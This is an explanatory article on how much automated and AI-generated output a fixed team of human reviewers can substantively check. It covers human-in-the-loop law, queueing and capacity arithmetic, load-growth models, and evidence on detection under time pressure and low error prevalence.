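# Limits of human review: how much automated output a fixed number of reviewers can check

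## What human review of automated output is meant to do

Human review of automated output means that a person checks what a computer system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be program code, a report, a letter to a customer, or a decision about a person, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for this work usually keep a person at the end of the process, partly because software cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. Tate and Yang (2026) note in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that the law treats generative AI tools as property. The tools therefore cannot hold duties, and accountability falls on people and on the organisations that use them.

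*Human in the loop* usually means that a person must examine an automated output, and can reject it, before it takes effect. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the term more broadly, for anyone involved in an individual decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because lawmakers so often put people into automated systems without making sure that they can do the job.

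Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, prefer a causal test. If no decision can be made without the person's contribution, the person is a "gate" and is *in* the loop. If the system makes decisions by default and the person can only block or change them, the person is a "switch" and is *on* the loop. One person can be both. A self-driving car may wait for the driver's consent before changing lanes but choose its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes.

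This difference matters once volume rises. If reviewers fall behind, work piles up at a gate and people start to complain, whereas at a switch the system carries on and the unexamined outputs take effect. However, someone who clicks "approve" without reading is still a gate under Baum and Laux's definition, since nothing moves without the click. They accept this, and add that the right causal position is no help unless the person also has the capacities, information and authority to use it.

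### Catching errors, exercising judgement, taking responsibility

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a human in the loop. Some have little to do with checking, such as preserving a job, slowing the system down, or showing that somebody acted. A reviewer of automated output is mainly there to catch errors, exercise judgement and answer for the result.

The most familiar purpose of human review is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with MIDAS, a fraud-detection system used by Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. MIDAS flagged people for fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. If they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had been involved, 44% of the fraud findings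 were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The figures favour review but also show its limits, since nearly half of the accusations were false even with a reviewer present. The difference between the two rates is also not a clean measure of what the reviewers added, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

Reviewers need judgement when output that is correct in general is wrong for the case at hand. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. Reading the output more carefully would not help, because the reviewer needs a fact that is not in it.

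Human review is also meant to make someone responsible for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame and shielding the system and the people who designed and bought it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the collision of the USS McCain, an American destroyer with touchscreen steering. Control of the ship had passed to the wrong station, and the notice on the screen was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop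 arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid turning that person into a scapegoat.

Overload affects the three jobs differently. Catching errors and exercising judgement both take time, and a reviewer who runs short of it does them worse. Formally taking responsibility requires only a signature, which takes a second whether or not the reviewer has read the document. An overloaded reviewer can therefore keep signing for every output long after they have stopped checking.

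### Substantive and nominal review

Review is *substantive* when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to find an error and stop the output. It is *nominal*, or rubber-stamping, when the reviewer records an approval without an examination that could have found an error. A careful reviewer who misses a subtle mistake has therefore still done substantive review, while approving a letter unread is nominal review even if the letter has no mistakes.

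Regulators have had to make this distinction because European and British data protection law puts special conditions on significant decisions that software makes alone. In AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority says that an organisation cannot avoid those conditions by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles with no real influence on the result, because this does not count as human involvement. The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office likewise says in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* that involvement must be active, and that a decision someone merely rubber-stamps is still "solely automated" in law.

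More detailed conditions appear in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance that the regulator put out for consultation in March 2026. According to a summary by a law firm, Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the reviewer must

- see the decision while it can still change,
- be able to alter the outcome,
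- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data on which the decision rested.

Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass* notes that occasional spot checks of automated decision-making (ADM) are not enough. California's privacy regulator has a similar test, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits*. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

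These conditions cover information and authority well but hardly address time. The Californian test arguably implies a minimum, since nobody can "review and analyse" a file in ten seconds, but it does not specify one. A firm could train its reviewers, give them full access and full powers, and then send them four hundred files a day. The law firm DLA Piper sees this as a weak point in many projects. In its commentary on the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), it describes organisations whose governance documents keep a person in the loop while the real workflow leaves that person little time.

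An organisation also has to supply time for every output, whereas it can grant authority once, in a job description, and provide most of the necessary information through training and access to the files. When volume rises, a fixed number of reviewers keep the same authority and training but have fewer minutes for each item. Review that once passed all three tests can then fail because reviewers no longer have enough time, even if nobody has changed the rules.

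### When writing took longer than checking

Organisations could neglect this for a long time because writing was slow. A report that took a week to write might take a day to check, so the time authors spent writing limited how much reached the reviewer. Tate and Yang estimate that the author spent about 80% of the total time on an advanced draft and the reviewer 20%. At that ratio, one full-time reviewer can keep up with four full-time authors, so a firm that hired in roughly that proportion had enough review without planning for it.

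Tate and Yang, who work on information management at Victoria University of Wellington, describe how generative AI has reversed the split of work between creators and reviewers. Their article was first published in May 2026 on The Conversation, where academics write for general readers. In the firms they describe, "content creators" who know how to prompt an AI tool produce proposals, reports and presentations, sometimes on subjects they know little about, and send them to experts for a "sanity check". A creator can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but the expert needs hours to read it, remove invented statements and rewrite what is left. The creator now does less than 20% of the work, and the reviewer does the rest.

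If generating a report takes 15 to 30 minutes and is a fifth of the work, checking it takes one to two hours. A creator who generated reports for a whole eight-hour day would produce 16 to 32 of them, and checking them would take 32 hours, or a full day's work for four reviewers. One reviewer used to serve four authors, so the number of reviewers needed per author has risen sixteenfold.

That is an upper bound on the problem, and the figures behind it are rough. They come from a panel discussion for business students and from conversations with firms, and nobody timed the work. The reviewer's share of the work would also rise if writing simply got faster and each review took as long as before. Reviewers become overloaded only if the creators use the time they save to produce more, or if the firm cuts the number of people who can check. There is some evidence of both. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito,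 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) in which authors who adopted large language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. That is a substantial rise, but far less than sixteenfold. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the aim was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

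The reversal also does not occur in every workplace. Naito is concerned with institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit and nothing keeps the number of submissions within what the reviewers can check. A hospital whose own doctors use AI to help with diagnosis is different, because the number of diagnoses depends on a caseload that the hospital controls.

The percentages also leave out the loss of unrecorded checking that used to happen during the writing. An author who spent 80% of the time on a draft, working through the sources for a week, would have noticed many of the mistakes along the way. When the creator lacks expertise and the draft takes twenty minutes, the reviewer may be the first person to read it with any understanding, and has to do that checking as well.

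Tate and Yang report that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". In the organisations they spoke with, experts burn out and leave, and the juniors who may replace them are more willing to trust AI-generated text and approve it quickly. LexBlog's *AI security a human in the loop is essential its not enough* (2026), a legal commentary, describes a similar decline, in which the reviewer becomes a bottleneck, managers streamline or reduce the review, sometimes informally, and scrutiny weakens as trust grows.

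### Bainbridge and the work that automation leaves over

Concern about how well people can check machines long predates generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and aircraft flight decks, argued that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Much of the rest is monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source where very little happened for no more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

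A second difficulty is that an operator who only watches gets no practice, and so may be inexperienced when something goes wrong and the plant needs an expert. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Tate and Yang ask whether the same problem will arise with expert reviewers, now that firms hire fewer juniors.

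Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator is given "an impossible task". The firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to make sure the computer is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's view where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

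The specific half-hour limit probably does not apply to someone who reviews reports or benefit decisions, because it comes from people watching for rare events on a display, whereas a reviewer has a new document to read each time. The log is a closer parallel, since a reviewer can approve a document without taking in its contents, just as someone can fill in a column of readings without taking in what they mean. The objection about checking applies only in part, because a reviewer with enough time can look up a citation or recalculate a total without matching the system's speed. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, but are less effective under time pressure. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review based on case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but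 that the ironies remained.

Bainbridge recommended that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even where this is not the most efficient way to run the system. She did not put a number on that rate for plant operators, and the legal tests do not set one for reviewers. At what volume does review stop being substantive, and what happens to the errors, and to the responsibility for them, after that?

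## How to calculate what a group of reviewers can check

Naito expresses the limit as an inequality, V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that people must check in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. If the review load, V × L, is at most C, every output can get a substantive review. If it is higher, coverage (the share of outputs that get a substantive review) can be at most C / (V × L).

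Part of this is arithmetic, since reviewers who have 1,800 minutes cannot spend 2,000. But L and C may not be stable numbers that an organisation can know in advance, because people hurry when a queue builds up, slow down when tired, and disagree about how deep a check should go. Naito calls the inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity" and suggests that institutions calibrate it from their own records, by comparing each reviewer's daily workload with missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals.

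Other writers have arrived at much the same formula. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) divides load by capacity and calls the ratio "verification pressure". At a pressure of five, reviewers can verify one claim in five. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, adds a term for checks that a machine can run at any volume. If m is the share of checking that machines can do, coverage is m + (1 − m) × C/(V × L). In Gan's example, machines do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so coverage is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If volume doubles, machines still do a fifth, but people have time for only a quarter of the rest, so coverage falls to 40%.

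### What takes up the reviewer's time

A review starts with reading, which takes longer the longer the document is. Naito divides the rest of L into triage, judgment and response.

*Triage* here means working out what kind of statement a passage makes, and so which standard applies to it. A fact should be true, an inference plausible, a calculation correct and an opinion justified. Suppose a generated market report contains the sentence "demand fell because of the price rise". This might be a finding from a customer survey or the model's own guess. The reviewer has to work out which it is before deciding whether to look for the survey or question the reasoning. Triage is unnecessary when all the output is of one kind, as with thermometer readings.

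*Judgment* is the check itself, such as opening the survey to see whether it supports the sentence. *Response* is what the reviewer or institution does next, such as writing a reasoned rejection, correcting the text or revising a treatment plan.

A more accurate model would not necessarily shorten every stage of review. Naito expects triage to take as long as before, because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement. Triage could take longer if reviewers cannot tell where a passage came from, although nobody has measured that effect. Judgment may get quicker, but largely because reviewers who seldom find errors check less. A careful reviewer has to open the same source whether the claim is true or false, so accuracy alone saves little time on judgment.

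Naito's argument that response work does not fall with accuracy is weaker. Naito reasons that this work grows with the number of accepted outputs, which is true where each accepted output creates a task for somebody, as when a doctor must revise a treatment plan. But response also includes correcting and rejecting bad drafts, and a better model produces fewer of them. Accepting more outputs also adds to the volume of work rather than the time each item takes. A better model is therefore most likely to save time on corrections. Reading, triage and judgment take about as long as before if reviewers check as thoroughly and the documents stay the same length.

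### Five reviewers and 200 documents

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for review after meetings and other work. Together they have 5 × 6 × 60 = 1,800 minutes a day. Each document has 4,000 words and ten claims worth checking, each of which takes three minutes.

Reading speed is the best-researched number in this calculation. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. At 238 words a minute, a 4,000-word document takes about 17 minutes to read. Adding 30 minutes to check the claims makes L about 47 minutes, so the team can review about 38 documents a day.

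Faster reading would not help much. The team could review 41 documents at 300 words a minute and 34 at 175. The time per claim matters more. The example assumes three minutes, which is probably too short when the reviewer has to find a source and read it. At six minutes per claim, the total falls to 23 documents. The example also leaves out the time spent on corrections. If one document in five needs a correction that takes half an hour, the average review takes six minutes longer, and the team can review 34 documents at three minutes per claim.

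Now suppose that 200 documents arrive each day. At the speed Tate and Yang describe, seven to thirteen people could generate that many in an eight-hour day. The load is about 9,400 minutes, more than five times the capacity, so coverage is 19%. Reviewing everything properly would take about 26 reviewers. If the five reviewers divide their time equally among the documents, each document gets nine minutes. In that time, an average reader would get only a little past the halfway point, without checking any claims.

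The same multiplication works for much larger groups. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 30,709 submissions in 2026, and about three reviewers read each paper. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review. At that rate, the reviews would take about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. This total depends on the two-hour figure, which is a guess rather than a measurement.

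### Waiting, thinner review or no review

If 200 documents arrive and the team has time to review 38, it can leave the rest waiting, spend less time on each document, or let some through without review.

If the remaining documents wait, the backlog grows by 162 a day. After a five-day week it reaches 810 documents, which would take about 21 working days to review at full depth. A document that arrives at the end of that week will wait a month, unless somebody moves it up the queue and delays the others.

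Reviewers could avoid the delay by checking less of each document, but they would have to cut a great deal. If they checked two claims per document instead of ten, L would fall to 23 minutes and they would still reach only 39% of the documents. If they only read the documents and checked no claims, they would get through 107. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that participants at hackathons, events where teams build software in a short time, also checked less under time pressure. Those who preferred AI contributions in small pieces that they could review accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Hackathon projects are usually prototypes, so participants may be more willing to skip checks than staff in a hospital or a bank, but both groups have to choose between checking and other urgent work.

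If the team keeps to its 47 minutes and no documents are held for later review, 162 documents a day go out unreviewed. The organisation may choose them deliberately, for instance because they carry little risk, or they may be the ones nobody reached. If someone clicks "approve" on them without checking them, the records will show 200 reviews even though only 38 took place.

Most overloaded teams probably let some work wait, rush some reviews and skip others. Delays harm the people waiting for a decision, while rushed or skipped reviews harm whoever later relies on an undetected error.

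### Why a team needs spare capacity

Documents wait even when the load is below capacity, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate times the average time each item spends there. If 30 documents arrive each day and an average of 60 are waiting or under review, the average document takes two working days. A manager can therefore calculate the delay from two counts, without timing any documents. The law applies to a system in a steady state. If arrivals persistently exceed capacity, the backlog and the delay keep growing.

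How much waiting there is depends on utilisation, which is the load as a share of capacity. In the simplest standard model one reviewer takes documents in order, they arrive at random, and review times vary around an average. If ρ is the utilisation, the average number of documents waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ). Little's law then gives the average time from arrival to completion as

service time / (1 − ρ).

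At 80% utilisation this is 1/0.2, or five times the time the review itself takes. At 95% it is 1/0.05, or 20 times.

One reviewer in the example can handle 7.7 documents a day, spending 47 minutes on each. At 80% utilisation, the reviewer receives about six a day and finishes each one an average of four working hours after it arrives. At 95%, the reviewer receives just over seven, and the average rises to nearly 16 working hours, or more than two and a half six-hour days. About one extra document a day makes the delay four times as long, because a reviewer who falls behind needs a quiet period to catch up, and there are very few quiet periods at 95%.

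Reviewers who share a queue finish documents sooner on average than reviewers with separate queues, because each document can go to whoever is free. The table gives the average time to completion as a multiple of the review time.

| Capacity in use | Documents a day for five reviewers | One reviewer alone | Five reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 31 | 5 | 1.6 |
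| 95% | 37 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 38 | 100 | 20.5 |

The team's capacity of 38 documents is therefore a maximum and a poor target. A team that wants to return documents within a couple of hours should plan for about 31. Even 31 is realistic only if any reviewer can take any document. If each reviewer covers a separate speciality, the team has five queues, and the figures for a lone reviewer apply to each.

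Reviewers may also spread their work less evenly than the model assumes. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) looked at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which gave reviewers 22 days in 2025. In one half of the data, 59.3% of the reviews that met the deadline arrived in the last 72 hours. Some of those reviewers may have finished earlier and waited to submit, but a plan that divides the reviewing equally over 22 days would not match when the reviews arrived.

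### When growing load overtakes capacity

V, L and C have been fixed so far, but Naito also works out what happens when they grow. The load starts at W₀ and grows by the same percentage g every year, so after t years it is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows by the same amount, aC₀, every year, so after t years it is C₀(1 + at). For example, a team of five that hires one more reviewer every year has a = 0.2. The starting slack, s, is C₀/W₀.

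Load catches up with capacity when

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Naito's Proposition 1:

t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g).

Since t is on both sides, one has to solve this numerically unless capacity is constant (a = 0). But if the load is growing and starts below capacity, there is exactly one date at which the load reaches capacity, because compound growth eventually outpaces any fixed yearly addition.

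Doubling capacity replaces s with 2s. If capacity is otherwise constant, this postpones the date by ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 30% growth that is 0.693/0.262, or 2.6 years, which is the time the load takes to double. For example, a load of 100 grows to 130 after one year, 169 after two and 220 after three. Postponing the date by another 2.6 years would require doubling capacity again, so a team that went from five reviewers to ten would have to go to twenty. At this rate of growth, permanently cutting the load by 95% would postpone the date by only 11.4 years.

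Suppose the five reviewers receive 20 documents a day and the number grows by 30% a year. With no hiring, the load passes their capacity in about two and a half years. If the firm doubles the team immediately, the load passes capacity in just over five years. Hiring one reviewer a year instead gives the same result, because the team also has ten members by then.

Naito prefers measures that slow the growth of the load, such as limits on submissions, because capacity affects the date only through a logarithm, while the growth rate is in the divisor. In the example, though, halving the growth rate to 15% postpones the date to a little over four and a half years, slightly less than doubling the team would. At these rates, halving growth helps more than doubling capacity only when the team has more than about three years left. A team that is nearly full needs more reviewers or less work now,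 since slower growth will help it mainly later. L can also still rise under a limit on the number of submissions, because people can make each one longer.

According to Naito, hiring can keep up indefinitely if capacity also compounds, at a rate h that is at least as high as load's growth rate g. The result that load eventually overtakes capacity therefore depends on two premises, that load compounds and that capacity does not.

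### Does load compound while capacity does not?

The best public counts come from scientific peer review. Arbuzov and colleagues report that NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025. It received 30,709 in 2026, which makes the average growth about 27% a year, with 42% in the last year. ICLR submissions grew from roughly 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, or about 50% a year. Both series look like compound growth. However, much of ICLR's increase came as the field expanded, and it began years before text generators were in common use. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that the ICLR counts do not show that automation caused the growth or that any particular reviewer was assigned more work.

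Growth in the rest of scientific publishing is slower but still fast by past standards. According to *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025 and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%. New papers on arXiv, a preprint server, rose by 14.3%. The number of published papers grew by about 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. These figures aren't directly comparable, because publishers reject many submissions, and a year or two of rapid growth could be a one-off jump.

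The result depends on whether output rises once or keeps growing. The rise in output among authors who adopted language models was a one-time gain, as Naito acknowledges, and does not show how their output will change the following year. If the team's 20 documents a day rose once by 89.3%, the largest of those gains, it would receive about 38 a day. The queue would be long, at 98% utilisation, but the load would stay within capacity. If the load instead grew by 30% a year, it would reach 38 a day in about two and a half years and then exceed capacity as it kept rising.

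In simulations, Naito assumes that volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time per item by 10% to 40%. There is no direct evidence for the time-per-item range. In the median run, an institution that relied on hiring alone ran out of capacity in year five, but this result follows from the assumed ranges and is not a forecast.

Raw counts can also be misleading. Fowlie (2026) discusses an apparent surge on arXiv early in the year that came from revisions of existing papers, not new ones. A short burst of submissions can overwhelm an office even without a trend. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

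The assumption that review capacity grows only by fixed steps is weaker now that some conferences require authors to review. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that ICLR's submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while its list of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of such a rule. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also requires qualified authors to review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026 for 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors. When each paper brings several potential reviewers, capacity can compound along with the number of submissions.

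However, Arbuzov and colleagues note that about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who met its requirements for reviewers. The rule also did not cover area chairs, the senior academics who weigh the reviews and help decide. Their number grew by only 31.9% from 2024 to 2025, and Gan and Gan calculate that submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An organisation with several stages of review therefore needs a separate C for each, because spare time at one stage does not relieve a shortage at another.

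Employers can expand quickly too. The open-access publisher MDPI hired 1,700 people in 2025, according to ALPSP (2026), a publishers' association, and *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026) puts its total staff at more than 8,000. If nobody left, its workforce grew by roughly a quarter while submissions rose by 12%. However, the new staff work on research integrity, editorial operations and technology, while outside academics review the papers.

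Elsewhere volunteers are harder to find. Achim cites data from a major submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number of acceptances did not fall, and the lower rate does not show that capacity shrank. In Achim's theoretical model, capacity could shrink because reviewers offer time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. When writing takes less effort, it is easier to make a weak paper look like a strong one, so an hour of reviewing achieves less and some reviewers withdraw. If this happens in practice, C falls as V rises, and load exceeds capacity sooner than Naito's formula implies.

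A larger pool of reviewers also doesn't guarantee that each review is as thorough as before. Gan finds that ICLR has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021, but that reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident. This is consistent with less thorough reviewing, although a short review can be good, and its length doesn't show how much time the reviewer spent.

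Naito's result therefore applies most clearly to institutions such as patent offices, which can hardly make applicants examine one another's work. A firm that generates its own documents can keep V × L within C by producing less or paying for more review.

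## How volume, speed and rare errors affect what reviewers catch

A reviewer with enough time can still miss an error, so even a team that keeps its load within capacity will let some through. If p is the share of outputs that contain an error and d is the detection rate, V outputs contain V × p errors. Reviewers catch V × p × d of them, and the number that pass is

V × p × (1 − d).

d is an average over all outputs, including any that nobody examined. In the example with five reviewers and 200 documents a day, coverage was 19%. If the reviewers found 80% of the errors in the documents they examined properly, d for the day's output would be about 15%.

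Naito uses the formula to argue that undetected errors rise with volume once the load exceeds capacity, because V goes up and d comes down. A better model lowers p, but undetected errors can still rise if output grows too. Suppose a firm's model produces 1,000 outputs a month with errors in 5% of them, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving 10 undetected. The firm then buys a model with a 2% error rate and, pleased with the results, raises output to 5,000 a month. The reviewers have less time for each output and catch only half of the errors, leaving 50 undetected.

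| | Outputs | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Better model, same detection | 5,000 | 2% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Better model, lower detection | 5,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Even if the reviewers had caught the same share of errors, the extra volume would have doubled the number that passed. Because they caught a smaller share, 50 passed. To keep that number at 10, they would have had to catch 90% of the errors, a higher share than they caught with a fifth of the work.

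With the better model, more errors go undetected in total, but the share of outputs containing an undetected error stays at 1%, so a customer who receives a single letter runs the same risk as before. Naito thinks the absolute number of failures matters most where errors do severe or irreversible harm. A firm could fairly reply that it also produced more than five times as many correct outputs. If detection fell below 50%, the risk from each output would rise too.

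The detection rates in the table are invented. Whether d really falls like this depends on how people check when they have less time, when errors are rare, when they have been checking for hours, and when they trust the machine.

### Less time for each item

In a pilot study that Evgeniya Sokolovskaya discusses in the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. The group made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. These are misses per scan, so they don't give the detection rate, which depends on how many scans had something to find. With only ten extra misses among five people, the size of the effect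 is very uncertain. Sokolovskaya says a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to an ordinary workload, would help confirm the result.

Evidence from ordinary practice is less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a retrospective comparison that found no detectable link between speed and errors. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans whose reports contained discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on control scans. X-rays gave a similar result. The samples were small (27 CT exams and 30 X-rays), and radiologists who set their own pace probably slow down for difficult scans, which are also the ones they are most likely to get wrong. The averages could therefore hide harm from rushing.

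Comparing whole shifts has the opposite problem. A radiologist who reads more exams has more chances to make a mistake, so busy shifts would contain more errors even if the risk per exam never changed. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with a diagnostic error and 34.1 on shifts without one. A more telling result is that mistakes of perception, where the radiologist overlooks something, happened on busier shifts than mistakes of interpretation (49.5 exams against 43.3). That would fit with hurried people looking less carefully. Muroff and Berlin complain in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* that many of the studies in this literature use few radiologists and few images.

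Patent examination offers far more data, and its reviewers check documents. The US Patent Office gives examiners roughly 10–15% less time per application with each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence applications gets 45.1 hours for each at the lowest grade studied and 23.4 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. As the hours roughly halved, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The overall grant rate was 68%.

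Time pressure pushes examiners towards approval because the law presumes that an application is valid. To reject one, an examiner must find and write down the reasons, and an examiner who runs out of time before finding any has to grant it. Rejections for obviousness take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Their share of all rejections fell by about five percentage points between the lowest and highest examiner grades. Reviewers of AI-generated letters have much the same incentive if they can approve a letter with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

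The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Some US applicants had sought protection for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Among these inventions, those approved by US examiners at the top grade were seven percentage points less likely to win patents at both foreign offices than those approved by examiners at the bottom grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as those at the lowest grade.

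Promotion changes more than the hours, so time may not explain the whole effect. Experience is an unlikely explanation, because grant rates tended to fall as examiners spent longer at a grade and then jump at the next promotion. Lighter supervision is harder to rule out, because examiners at the top grades sign off their own decisions and supervisors may informally relax their oversight at earlier promotions too. Frakes and Wasserman think time matters more, because examiners cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection, which they would have little reason to do if they were merely slacking. The study is strong evidence that less time makes review more lenient, but it can't be used to calculate d because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved rejection.

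### When errors are rare

People also become worse at finding things that seldom occur, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare. A better model may therefore not make review easier, because its errors are rarer and reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

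Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two changes that would explain the low-prevalence effect. Searchers demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. As a result, they find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. This is sensible up to a point, because if only one document in a hundred contains an error, a slightly odd sentence is probably fine.

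The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among professionals doing their normal work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study at an urban hospital, where researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in this workload, where cancer is rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half of the patients had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Some of the difference may have come from the test setting, where radiologists had no other patients waiting and no reason to worry about calling a healthy woman back.

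A second reader would seem an obvious safeguard. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show when it fails. They analysed an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. Students who knew that 10% of the cells would be cancerous missed 51% of those cells on average. When the researchers took a majority vote of seven judgements, the result was slightly worse than that of the average student. If each person finds a target with probability q, a majority of three independent people finds it with probability

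q³ + 3q²(1 − q),

which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. Voting amplifies whatever most people do, and here most people missed the target. Requiring only one reviewer to raise an objection would avoid this, at the price of more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. In the images the researchers wanted labelled, 20% of the cells were cancerous. They mixed in practice images, on which people learned whether they had answered correctly. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the practice images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancers in the other images and raised more false alarms. Those other images had not changed, so people's expectations must account for at least part of the prevalence effect.

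Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later project, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one improved detection, by giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Giving reviewers more time may therefore do little to restore the detection they lose when errors are rare.

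How rare an error has to be before reviewers start to overlook it varies a great deal between tasks, so an organisation cannot take a safe error rate from one task and apply it to another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from about 200 million searches in an airport-security game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Students missed half of the cancerous cells even at a rate of 10%, probably because the cells were harder to recognise than the items in the game.

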